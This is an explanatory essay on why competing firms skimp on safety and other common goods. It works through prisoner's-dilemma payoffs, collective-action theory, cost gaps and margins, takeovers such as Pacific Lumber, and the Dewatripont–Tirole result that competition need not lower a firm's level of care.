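# Why competing firms give up safety and other common goods, and how regulation can change the outcome

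## The prisoner's dilemma among competing firms

Firms that compete for the same customers sometimes do harm that none of their owners wants. A factory owner may want to treat the factory's waste but not do it, because rivals who skip the expense can charge less. Economists most often study such situations with a model from game theory called the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had shown restraint. Much of the case for regulation rests on this model, because a rule that binds every firm keeps any of them from gaining an advantage by skipping the expense. Whether the model fits a given industry depends largely on who suffers the harm.

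Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice, but the colleagues did not. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one. Albert Tucker added the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In his story, a prosecutor offers each of two robbers freedom if he confesses and his partner stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

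### Two firms

Two firms, A and B, take the place of the prisoners. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful and pay for a safeguard or to be careless, save the cost and let the harm happen. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in any unit of profit.

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A careless** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

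These numbers could describe two firms selling a product that people buy only while they trust it. If both firms are careful, the public keeps trusting the product and each firm earns 3. If only A is careless, it still benefits from much of the trust that B pays to maintain, and it undercuts B's price and takes B's customers, so A earns 5 and B earns 0. If both are careless, the public gradually loses trust in the product and each firm earns 1.

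Game theorists call the four payoffs the temptation T (here 5), the reward R (3), the punishment P (1) and the sucker's payoff S (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. Carelessness is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever B does, and A can work this out without knowing B's payoffs. B faces the same payoffs, so it is careless too. Both end up with 1 when both could have had 3 by being careful.

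Neither firm can fix this alone. If both are careless, each gets 1, and a firm that switches to being careful drops to 0. If both are careful, each gets 3, and a firm that switches to being careless gets 5. Both firms being careless is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium. Promising each other to be careful does not change the payoffs, so each firm still gains 2 by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

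Both firms can end up careless even if only one has the original payoffs. Suppose B's owners dislike cutting corners so much that being the only careless firm is worth 2 to them instead of 5. B would now be careful if A were. But A still does better by being careless whatever B does. Because B knows this, it expects 0 from being careful and 1 from being careless, so it is careless too, and both firms get 1 again.

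The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, but their exact sizes determine whether the pair does best when both firms are careful. In this example it does, because two careful firms earn 6 between them, while one careful and one careless firm earn 5. If the temptation payoff were 7, the firms could do better by taking turns at being careless, for an average of 3.5 each.

### Ten firms

Most industries have more than two firms. Suppose there are n firms, and each careful firm pays a cost c and gives a benefit b to every firm, including itself. If k firms are careful, a careless firm gets kb and a careful one gets kb − c.

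A careful firm pays c and gets back only b from its own effort, so carelessness is the dominant strategy when c is greater than b. But when c is less than nb, every firm is better off if all n are careful, since each then gets nb − c instead of the zero it gets when none are. The firms therefore face a dilemma when c is between b and nb. If c is less than b, each firm buys the safeguard out of self-interest, and if c is greater than nb, the safeguard isn't worth its price even to the whole industry.

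Take n = 10, b = 1 and c = 4.

| Number of careful firms | Each careful firm gets | Each careless firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | – |

If all ten firms are careful, each gets 6. If one becomes careless, it gets 9 and the other nine get 5 each. A firm gets 3 more by being careless, however many of the others are careful, but if all ten are therefore careless, each gets 0.

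In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group who each look after themselves will not serve the group's interest unless someone coerces them or rewards each of them separately for doing their share. This holds even when every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it. His argument contradicted social scientists' long-held assumption that people with a common interest will act on it, much as individuals act on their own interests.

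Olson made an exception for small groups, where some members may act voluntarily, though usually too little. He also noticed that small members tend to exploit large ones. For example, if one of the ten firms is so large that it gains 5 from any firm's care, including its own, it will pay the 4 by itself. The other nine will each gain 1 as free riders, firms that benefit from others' care without paying for it.

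*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) examines what happens between nobody being careful and everybody being careful. It begins with a magazine report on why ice hockey players didn't wear helmets, even after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious brain injury from a stick blow. "It's foolish not to wear a helmet. But I don't," one player said, because the others didn't. He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

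For any such situation, Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain from restraint when everyone outside it carries on as before. In the ten-firm example the answer is five. Five careful firms get 1 each, which is better than the 0 they would get if no firm were careful, while the five free riders get 5 each. The careful firms may well resent this, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out for groups of this kind, they can't punish free riders by giving up without hurting themselves. The group is also unstable. Any member that quits while the others stay gets 4 instead of 1, and the four who remain then only break even.

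Schelling also found that a careful group can grow so large that the remaining firms have nothing to gain by joining it, even together. With five firms careful, the other five get 5 each and would get 6 each if they all joined, so they could gain from an agreement of their own. With seven firms careful, the other three already get 7 each and would get only 6 if they all joined.

Firms can remove the dilemma by forming associations that bind their members. Suppose the ten firms form two associations of five. Care costs each member 4, and the care taken by its own association's firms brings it 5, so each association chooses care whatever the other does. If care costs each member 6 instead, the dilemma reappears between the two associations.

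The minimum of five may not hold as an industry grows. Schelling contrasted a lighthouse with a whale hunt. If five shipowners can profitably share the cost of a lighthouse, it stays profitable for them even if fifty others use the light for free. But when some whalers limit their catch, newcomers who hunt without limit take the whales they leave. With enough newcomers, restraint leaves the whalers who practice it no better off, however many of them there are. An industry's reputation for safety is probably more like the whale hunt, since one careless entrant can damage it for every firm.

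### Harm to the industry and harm to outsiders

So far, every benefit of care has gone to the firms themselves, as it does in some real cases. Two brands may advertise mainly to take customers from each other, and both would save money if both cut back. An accident at one plant may turn the public against every company in the industry. Firms in this position would welcome a common rule, just as the hockey players would have welcomed one that protected their own heads.

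Suppose there are still ten firms and care still costs each of them 4, but the 10 units of benefit from each firm's care all go to people who live downstream. (Economists call an effect on people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality.) If all ten firms are careful, the people downstream gain 100 and the firms lose 40. The net gain is 60, the same as before, but the firms now do best when none of them is careful. They are not trapped, and if they met to set a policy, they would agree to go on polluting. An association that could bind all its members would have solved the earlier problem, but it would not solve this one.

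In mixed cases, where care benefits both the firms and outsiders, the industry as a whole favors a rule if c < nb, with b counting only the benefit that reaches each firm. Suppose each firm's care still produces 10 units of benefit, half for outsiders and half split among the ten firms at 0.5 each. Then nb is 5, more than the cost of 4, and the industry favors the rule. If each firm's share falls to 0.3, nb is 3 and the industry prefers no rule, although society would still get 10 units of benefit for every 4 spent.

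Some prisoner's dilemmas benefit outsiders. Pendergraft (2022), in *Game Theory*, describes two suppliers of ball bearings who undercut each other until both sell at the lowest price that keeps them in business. The suppliers lose and their customers gain, which is one reason price-fixing is illegal. Following the philosopher Joseph Heath, he gives a similar example from sport. Sprinters who all train hard finish in roughly the order they would have without training, but spectators see better races. Schelling warned in a footnote that, for people caught in such a game, organising a disciplined choice "is their problem, not necessarily ours". His examples included racketeers enforcing a code of silence and conspirators setting up a monopoly.

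Whether anyone should help an industry out of a prisoner's dilemma depends on more than the firms' payoffs. A price war and a race to skimp on waste treatment can have the same payoffs for the firms, but the public wants the price war to continue and the skimping to stop.

### Chicken and assurance

Small changes to the four payoffs produce two other games that are easy to mistake for the prisoner's dilemma.

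| | Both careful | Careless alone | Careful alone | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The worst outcome is that neither swerves. Among firms, the game describes a harm so bad that a firm would rather pay for the safeguard alone than have nobody pay. Neither choice is dominant, because a firm wants to be careless if its rival is careful and careful if its rival is careless. There are therefore two equilibria, each with one firm paying and the other riding free, and the firms disagree over which of them should pay. With these numbers, a firm should be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is below one third. The textbook passage *Social Dilemmas*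 gives the everyday example of a busy parent asked to bring refreshments to a school party, who would most like somebody else to do it, would next prefer to share the job, and would do all of it rather than have no party.

In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a firm earns less by being careless alone than it does when both firms are careful. Care by both firms is then an equilibrium, and so is carelessness by both. With these numbers, a firm does better to be careful if the chance that the other will be careful is above one half. Schelling thought that communication alone might be enough to secure cooperation here, since nobody has a reason to break an agreement once everyone expects the others to keep it, whereas a prisoner's dilemma calls for coercion or an enforceable contract. Cooperation can still fail when there are many firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example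 of a lake that a single polluter would spoil. If ten firms share the lake and each of the other nine independently has an even chance of being careful, the chance that all nine are careful is 1 in 512, so a firm that pays for care will almost certainly waste its money.

### The commons and Moloch

The popular form of the argument dates from 1968, when Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in the journal *Science*. Most of the article argued for limits on the freedom to have children, but readers remembered a short passage about herdsmen on an open pasture, which Hardin credited to the nineteenth-century economist William Foster Lloyd. Each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." If an extra cow earns its owner 4 and costs each of ten herdsmen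 1 in lost grazing, this is the same as the ten-firm example. One difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that a pasture can feed some cows without harm, so a rule that cleared it completely would also be a mistake.

Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other, but Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying people who do. In her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she reported that simply letting participants communicate led them to overharvest less and earn more together, which the theory above does not predict. She also cited large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always protect a resource better than its users do. These findings count against treating Hardin's argument as a law of nature. They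 are weaker evidence about rival companies, because farmers who share a canal must deal with each other again next season, and repeated dealings change their incentives.

Bloggers call the idea Moloch, after an ancient god whom the poet Allen Ginsberg used as a symbol of the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, applied the name to what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors must sacrifice something they value to keep up. One of his examples has a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each polluting farm costs every farm $1, and a filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300. If all the farms filter, each earns $700. If one farm removes its filter, it earns $999 and the rest earn $699, but if every farm does so, all earn nothing. In the notation above, n is 1,000, b is 1 and c is 300, and the smallest group that gains by filtering has 301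 members. Some of Alexander's other examples are harsher, such as an employer who would like to pay workers more but would go bankrupt doing it. That conclusion depends on how firms compete on price, which the fish farm example leaves out.

Nintil's blog reply *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* objects that this account is too gloomy because it assumes people are entirely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. The fish farms offer a rough check. Suppose each farmer values a dollar in a neighbour's pocket at five cents. A filter is then worth $1 to its owner plus five cents for each of 999 neighbours, or about $51. So the objection holds for cheap filters, which a little kindness would get installed. But to buy the $300 filter alone, a farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents.

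## When a single firm cannot afford the better choice

The employer in Alexander's example would like to pay workers more but would go bankrupt doing it. Whether a firm can survive making the better choice depends on what that choice costs, what buyers will pay for it and how much the firm earns on each sale.

Suppose a safeguard adds c to the cost of each unit sold. (In the ten-firm example, c was the cost of care for a whole firm, but from here on it is a cost per unit.) Buyers will pay v more for a product that has the safeguard, and the safeguard spares outsiders harm worth h. Society gains if c is less than v + h, but the firm gets back only v, so it can recover its cost only if c is at most v. When c lies between v and v + h, the safeguard benefits society but loses the firm money.

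Suppose a safeguard costs c = $2 a unit and is worth v = $0.50 to buyers and h = $5 to outsiders. Each safeguarded unit then brings $5.50 of benefit, for a net gain of $3.50. But a firm that installs the safeguard alone can raise its price by only $0.50, so it loses $1.50 a unit. This difference, c − v, is the cost gap. With these values of v and h, any safeguard that costs between $0.50 and $5.50 a unit would produce a net gain overall but a loss for a firm that installs it alone.

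### Will not and cannot

Who closes the gap depends on the firm's margin, which is the price minus the cost per unit. Suppose the product costs $10 to make without the safeguard, including materials, wages and the return that investors require.

| | Margin of $4 | Margin of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price without the safeguard | $14.00 | $11.00 |
| Most that buyers will pay with it | $14.50 | $11.50 |
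| Cost with it | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Margin with it | $2.50 | −$0.50 |

A firm interested only in profit always leaves the safeguard out, because doing so earns $1.50 more per unit, whether its margin is $4 or $40.

A well-meaning owner might cover the $1.50 gap, but only if the owner cares enough about the harm and the firm's margin is at least as large as the gap. Giving up $1.50 to spare strangers $5 appeals only to someone who values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents or more. With a $4 margin, the firm still makes $2.50 on each careful sale, so the owner is free to choose. With a $1 margin, it loses 50 cents on each careful sale, or $50,000 a year if it sells 100,000 units. A rich owner could cover that loss for a while, but most companies could not for long. Replacing a greedy owner with a caring one would therefore help at the first firm, but would usually not keep the second firm making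 the careful choice for long.

Managers sometimes give another reason, that the law obliges them to maximise profit. Martin Shkreli said so after his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, think he was wrong, since he could have justified refusing the increase by the damage it would do to the company's reputation, without fear of shareholders' lawsuits. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argues that American law gives managers considerable discretion to sacrifice profits for the public good. If so, what stops a well-meaning American company from making the better choice is usually the market rather than the law.

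### How competition removes the margin

Suppose firm A installs the safeguard, firm B does not, and their products are otherwise identical. Buyers don't mind which they get when A charges $14.50 and B charges $14. At those prices A earns $2.50 a unit and B earns $4. If B cuts its price to $12, A has to cut to $12.50 and earns 50 cents. If B cuts to $11.49, A would have to sell at $11.99, a cent below its cost, so it leaves the market or drops the safeguard. B still earns $1.49 a unit and now has A's customers. One careless rival with enough capacity can therefore remove A's choice. If there are two careless rivals, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $10 and almost no margin is left.

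This depends on buyers switching firms to save a few cents. If they prefer one firm's brand, location or design, a rival that cuts its price wins only some of them, and the preferred firm keeps part of its margin.

Even then, a margin attracts newcomers. If firms earn $4 a unit above all their costs, investors will build more plants, and the extra output will push the price down until the margin is gone. A newcomer that skips the safeguard starts with a $1.50 advantage over a careful firm. The economist William Baumol thought easy entry could discipline even an industry with few firms, because newcomers can enter whenever prices rise above cost. He called such markets contestable, and Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992) applied the idea to business ethics in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*. They proposed that perfect competition encourages lower quality and makes it hard for firms to be socially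 responsible.

Some firms can protect a common good even with no profit margin, because some buyers will pay more for it. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market with free entry and price competition in which only some buyers care about a common good. Some firms end up selling the plain product at cost, and others sell a cleaner version at a price that exactly covers the extra expense. Neither kind of firm makes a profit above its costs, and the cleaner version stays on sale without anyone having to make a sacrifice.

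But offering a clean version does not solve the problem, because the buyers who care face the same dilemma as the ten firms. Suppose ten neighbours drink from one river, and each clean unit costs $2 more and is worth 50 cents to every one of them. Even if all ten bought clean units, a firm could win any of them over by offering the plain version for $2 less. Besley and Ghatak found the same weakness in their market: a higher standard could make everyone better off, but rivals would undercut any firm that offered it. They also cite British data from 2005 in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but only about 5% consistently bought that way. An estimate of v based on what people tell pollsters is therefore likely to be too high.

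A firm with market power can absorb a cost that would drive a competitive firm out of business, the law professor Mark Roe argues in *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021). His example is a steel mill that pays $600 a ton for raw material, $300 for labor and $100 for capital, and sells steel in a competitive market for $1,000 a ton. If campaigners persuade it to adopt a programme that costs $50 a ton and has no financial return, it cannot charge $1,050, because its customers would go elsewhere. It also cannot take the $50 from its suppliers, workers or investors, who can all get the going rate from someone else. So it shrinks, perhaps only as fast as its equipment wears out, and eventually closes. A monopolist with the same costs that charges $1,120 can fund the programme, still pay its suppliers, workers and investors in full, and keep $70 a ton in extra profit.

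Milton Friedman, the best-known opponent of corporate social responsibility, made the same distinction in 1962, according to a Jotwell review of Roe's article. He observed that the manager of a purely competitive firm has no room to worry about social responsibility, while the manager of a monopoly has profits to allocate.

Roe cites a good deal of evidence that fits. Wages in banking fell after deregulation exposed banks to more competition. Between 2005 and 2014, activist shareholders pressed more than 600 companies on social and environmental matters, and they succeeded more often at those with a larger market share. Roe also reports findings that don't fit. For example, American manufacturers took up more social programmes after tariff cuts, apparently to stand out from foreign rivals. In the model's terms, they were looking for buyers with a higher v, and a firm can do that with no margin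 to spare. The link between profit and good conduct may also run partly the other way, since a good reputation can raise profits.

Market power is also an expensive way to pay for care. The monopolist in Roe's example gets its $120 by selling less steel at a higher price, so a customer who would have paid $1,050 gets none. The firm has no obligation to spend the money on anyone but its shareholders.

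### Ethics as something owners buy

The economist Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treated ethical conduct as a normal good, one that people buy less of when their income falls. When competitors cut costs by unethical means, market prices fall, which reduces the owner's income and willingness to pay for ethics. In this account, a conscientious owner gives up ethical conduct gradually, rather than holding out until the margin falls below $1.50, as the margin condition seems to imply.

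Suppose the owner sells 100,000 units a year, so the safeguard costs $150,000 a year after subtracting the extra that buyers pay for it. At a $4 margin, the owner's income falls from $400,000 to $250,000. At a $2 margin, it falls from $200,000 to $50,000. The firm can still afford the safeguard at the lower margin, but many owners who would have paid for it at $4 will no longer do so.

Shleifer applied the idea to five practices that people usually blame on greed:

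- **Child labor.** Children are cheaper to hire than adults, even allowing for what they produce. A firm that hires them can lower its prices, and its rivals must follow or earn less.
- **Corruption.** A bribe that gets a firm out of a larger tax bill lowers its costs, so the practice spreads among its competitors. Neither side has a reason to report it. A bribe demanded on top of the full fee raises the firm's costs, which gives the firm a reason to complain.
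- **Executive pay.** When investors misjudge shares, a manager who can talk up the price gives the company cheap finance. Companies then bid against each other for such managers, even if they add nothing to profits.
- **Earnings manipulation.** Flattering accounts also raise the share price. During the technology bubble some young companies paid their running costs by issuing shares, and might not have survived with plainer accounts.
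- **Commercial activities by universities.** Income from sport, commercial research and online courses helps a university compete for staff and students, so others feel they must earn it too.

Shleifer used these examples to illustrate a mechanism. He did not measure how much of each practice competition causes, or argue that all five do harm on balance. He noted that for many poor families, the alternative to child labor is malnutrition.

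He was sceptical of the usual remedies. Waiting for consumers to punish bad firms takes too long, because most shoppers look for a low price and pay little attention to who made their shoes. Moral appeals can work on a company like Nike, whose name earns it more profit than it needs to survive, but they rarely work on a competitor without such profits. He also expected little from regulation where the state is weak at enforcing it.

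Shleifer nonetheless thought that competition probably promotes ethical behavior in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth. People in richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct, as shoppers and through their governments, and they tend to extend their ethical concern beyond their own group. In the model, growth raises v, and the safeguard in the example would pay for itself once v reached $2. That may be a good reason to favor competition over several decades, but it does little for a subcontractor that has a margin of $1 today and, as Shleifer said, could not survive by counting on a change in public taste.

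### Safeguards that buyers cannot see

So far we have assumed that buyers know which product has the safeguard. Often they can't tell, even after using the product, and then v can fall to zero.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether their car is good but buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average gets worse and buyers offer even less. The market can shrink until only bad cars, or "lemons" in American slang, are left.

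Even safeguards that protect the buyers themselves can disappear in the same way. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $2 per unit, and buyers would pay $3 more for a product they knew had it. If buyers could check, the market would provide the safeguard. If they can't check but believe that half the firms are careful, they will pay $1.50 extra for any firm's product. Careful and careless firms then get the same price, and the careful ones earn $2 less on each unit. As firms drop the safeguard, buyers learn to expect less and the premium shrinks towards zero. In the end no firm has the safeguard, and one that installed it would face a gap of the full $2. With the earlier numbers, the gap would grow from $1.50 to $2, and an owner with a margin of $1.75 could no longer afford the safeguard.

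Sometimes buyers prefer the product without the safeguard. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) mention officials who choose the contractor that bribes them and doctors who overprescribe opioids to patients who want them. In such cases, v is below zero. If buyers would pay $1 less for a product with the $2 safeguard, the gap is $3.

### Investors who buy the firm

A firm with a healthy margin, buyers who trust it and an owner who wants to use the money well can still lose the ability to make the better choice if its shares are for sale. Hart and Zingales describe a company that can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. The clean option is better for society, because the polluting one yields only $90 after subtracting the damage. Shareholders who count each dollar of damage at more than about 83 cents would vote for the clean option.

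Suppose the company has 100 shares, each worth $1 while it stays clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.20 a share to anyone who sells, and announces that if he gets control he will force out the remaining shareholders at $1.10. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold has $1.20 and can buy another share for $1. If it succeeds, a shareholder who sold has $1.20 and one who refused has $1.10. Selling is better either way, and since one small holding almost certainly won't decide the outcome, even a shareholder who cares about keeping the company clean feels little responsibility for it. So they all sell, including those who would have voted against the bidder's plan, and he gets a company worth $150 for $120.

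No similar pressure pushes companies to become cleaner, because an investor who bought the polluting company for $150 and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift" of public companies towards indifference to the harm they cause. They add that the unrestricted takeover market they describe no longer exists in the United States. Delaware court decisions have made it hard to offer the last sellers a much lower price, and poison-pill defences in effect force a bidder to hold a vote.

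Without a lower price for those who refuse, small shareholders also have a reason to keep their shares. If the polluting company will be worth $1.50 a share, they do better by holding on than by selling for $1.20. Bond and Levit (2026), in *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, show that this temptation offsets the feeling of being too small to matter and protects against harmful takeovers. But they also found that some kinds of conscience make these takeovers easier, because shareholders who mainly want to avoid owning a harmful company are eager to sell before the takeover. They think this can explain why the tobacco company Philip Morris International was able to buy Vectura, a British maker of inhaled medicines for asthma and other lung diseases, for £1.1 billion in 2021. Thirty-five health organisations warned against the sale, yet holders of 75% of the shares accepted, including many funds whose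 mandates nominally excluded tobacco.

The best-known case of a corporate raider ending a company's restraint is that of the Pacific Lumber Company, which logged redwoods in northern California. *A Tale of Two Owners*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company had mostly cut selectively, leaving some old trees to shelter the seedlings, while other companies cleared their land. It paid college tuition for workers' children and had no debt. By the mid-1980s its managers found that conservative logging and good finances had made it an "ideal target" for a raider, and an analyst told the newspaper that the timberland was thought to be worth substantially more than the shares. The financier Charles Hurwitz bid for the company through his firm Maxxam in late 1985, and Maxxam took it over in 1986 for about $900 million, $770 million of it borrowed. He announced that the company would double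 its pace of logging to pay off the debt. The annual harvest rose from 137 million to 248 million board feet, according to a later report in the same newspaper, *Firm's Plan to Curb Timber Cutting Called 'Fairy Tale'*.

In *Ancient redwoods and the politics of finance*, DeAngelo and DeAngelo (1998) dispute part of this, concluding that the takeover was not to blame for the threat to Headwaters, the company's most valuable ancient forest. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Business Journal gives some of their reasons, though its author worked with a law firm that represented Pacific Lumber. The founding family owned less than 5% of the shares by the time of the bid. The old managers had already logged 91% of the company's land, and at their pace they would have finished the untouched forest by about 1999. They had cut selectively largely because a California law took land off the tax rolls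 once a company had felled 70% of its timber. The company also owned 30% more timber than they thought, because they had not surveyed it since 1956. According to the piece, the company could also have paid the interest on its debt without cutting more.

Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that the old-growth trees would have lasted 30 or 40 years at the old pace, which seems to contradict the date of 1999. Both could be right if the officials were also counting old trees scattered through areas the company had already partly logged. The takeover probably explains the speed of the logging better than it explains the danger to Headwaters, which the old owners seem to have planned to cut anyway. Some of the restraint that made Pacific Lumber a target may have come from a mistake about how much timber it had. That wouldn't have mattered to a bidder, because the shares were cheap for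 what the land could yield either way.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

An owner who can't afford the safeguard can still stop selling the product, but whether that reduces the harm depends on how much of the lost supply rivals replace. Suppose the firm sells 1,000 units a year, which cause $5,000 of harm, and earns $1 on each. By stopping, the owner gives up $1,000 a year. If rivals with spare capacity supply the same 1,000 units at the same price, the harm is still $5,000. If the rivals are short of capacity and replace only 600 units, the harm falls by $2,000.

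The excuse is therefore true when rivals can easily make up the missing output, and partly or wholly false when they depend on something scarce, such as a rare skill or a plant that takes years to build. It doesn't apply to an owner with a $4 margin who could install the safeguard, because that firm can charge the same as before, keep its customers and prevent the whole $5,000 of harm without being replaced. But if the product itself is the harm, as with weapons for a dictator, there may be no safeguard to install. Then even a very profitable firm can only refuse the sale, and it matters again whether rivals could supply the product instead.

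Dewatripont and Tirole show that the excuse "if I don't do it, a rival will" assumes that the seller has scruples but would lose sales by acting on them, that buyers gain from the misconduct, and that the seller judges an action by its final consequences. A doctor who objects to writing false sick notes, however many other doctors write them, cannot use this excuse. They also point out that in markets where firms compete by deciding how much to produce, a firm's scruples do not change its rivals' output, so rivals do not replace what it declines to sell. They go on to argue that stiffer competition need not make firms behave worse.

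Hart and Zingales raise a harder version of the problem, in which a careful firm may lose its market to a rival that does more harm than the firm would have done by being a little careless. If the firm's careless product would cause $3 of harm a unit and the rival's causes $5, outsiders are better off if the firm stays in business and does some harm. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do a bad thing because others would do it anyway.

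People sometimes excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments in which someone else might take a selfish option if the participant turned it down. A 2017 version of the paper reported that participants used this excuse when there was no social norm marking the selfish act as immoral, but not when there was one. The published version is more cautious, and presents the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

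Such norms may offer weaker protection in a real market, where one trader can serve many customers. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, compared experimental markets in which each person could trade one unit with markets in which each could trade several. A trader who refuses usually prevents a trade in the one-unit markets, but in the multi-unit markets the least scrupulous traders can take up whatever the others turn down, so they determine how much the market sells. According to the summary in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, moral standards eroded completely in the multi-unit markets because of the replacement excuse.

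## Whether stiffer competition makes firms behave worse: the theory

Dewatripont and Tirole argue that stiffer competition does not, in general, make firms behave worse. The examples above seem to suggest otherwise, because in them competition took away the margin that a well-meaning owner needed to pay for a safeguard. But in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a firm chooses the same level of care whether it faces two rivals or fifty, provided that prices are free to move and the firm can cover its costs. They call this the irrelevance result.

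### Deriving the irrelevance result

Each supplier chooses a price, p, and a moral level, a, which might stand for how much of its waste it treats or how honestly it describes its product. A higher a usually raises the cost of a unit, c(a). It also changes how much buyers want the product, expressed in money as φ(a). Buyers compare suppliers by their net price, p + φ(a). If a higher a makes the product worth 50 cents more to buyers, φ falls by 50 cents. If buyers dislike a higher a, as a patient who wants a false sick note dislikes a strict doctor, φ rises. Each unit also has an effect W(a) on other people, and the supplier's owner values a dollar of that effect at α dollars of profit.

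If D is the number of units that buyers want at a given net price, the owner picks p and a to maximise

(p − c(a) + αW(a)) × D(p + φ(a))

The first bracket is what one sale is worth to the owner, in money and conscience together. Call it m. At the best price, a tiny increase in p leaves the total unchanged, because the extra money on every unit just offsets the sales lost. Writing D′ for the change in demand when the net price rises (a negative number), this gives

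D + m × D′ = 0

At the best level of care, a tiny increase in a also leaves the total unchanged. It changes the worth of each sale by αW′ − c′, and it changes the net price by φ′, which gains or loses some sales:

(αW′ − c′) × D + m × D′ × φ′ = 0

The price equation makes m × D′ equal to −D. After that substitution every term in the care equation contains D, so D cancels and leaves

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

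The owner adds care until the production cost and lost appeal to buyers from a little more of it would outweigh its value to the owner's conscience. This choice does not depend on demand, and so it does not depend on the number of rivals or how readily buyers switch between them.

The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that a firm either has or lacks. The $2 safeguard from the previous section was worth 50 cents to buyers and $5 to outsiders, so α again has to be at least 0.3 for the firm to adopt it. As long as the firm can still make a profit, the size of its margin doesn't affect this threshold.

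In this version, the owner counts only the harm from the firm's own product. Dewatripont and Tirole show that the result also holds if the owner counts the harm done by the whole industry, and if firms compete by choosing quantities rather than prices.

### Why fiercer competition cancels out

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units, and a little more care would make each of them worth 10 cents less to buyers. Under mild competition, the firm might earn a margin of $4 a unit and lose 25 sales by taking that care, which would cost it $100. Under fierce competition, it might lose 100 sales, but its margin would be only $1 a unit, so it would again lose $100.

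The two losses match because the firm has already chosen its best price. If adding 10 cents to the net price drove away customers worth less than $100 in profit, the firm would already have raised its price, and if they were worth more, it would have cut its price. (The margin here includes whatever the owner's conscience adds to or takes from a sale.) The firm could also keep all its customers by cutting its price by 10 cents, which would cost the same $100.

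None of this means that the level of care will be high. Suppose the owner of the firm with the $2 safeguard values a stranger's dollar at only 10 cents, which makes the safeguard worth 50 cents a unit to the owner. Suppose workers would also accept 30 cents a unit less in pay to work for a cleaner firm, and investors 20 cents less in return. With the 50 cents from buyers, that adds up to $1.50, which is less than the $2 cost, so the firm leaves the safeguard out. It would do the same as a monopolist. Another 50 cents of concern from any of these people would be enough for the firm to include the safeguard.

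The result concerns care per unit, but total harm also depends on how many units people buy. If stiffer competition lowers prices and sales rise by a fifth, harm rises by a fifth even if no firm becomes less careful. Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge that more competition can make society worse off if the extra buyers would otherwise have done something cleaner.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly about psychology. Shleifer thought that owners spend less on ethical conduct as their income falls. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an owner values a stranger's dollar the same whether she earns $50,000 or $400,000. If that value, α, instead falls as the owner gets poorer, competition does lower care, even in a firm that can easily cover its costs.

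### Where the result fails

The cancellation happens only if margins shrink as competition grows, and they can't shrink if a regulator sets the price. Suppose a doctor earns a fixed fee of $50 for a visit that costs $20 to provide, and 100 patients want false sick notes. If ten would go elsewhere when refused, refusing them all loses the doctor $300 in profit. If more doctors open nearby and 60 would go elsewhere, the loss is $1,800. Competition then makes behavior worse, and a higher fee adds to the temptation. Where patients or customers value good conduct, competition has the opposite effect, because firms that can't cut prices compete by being more careful.

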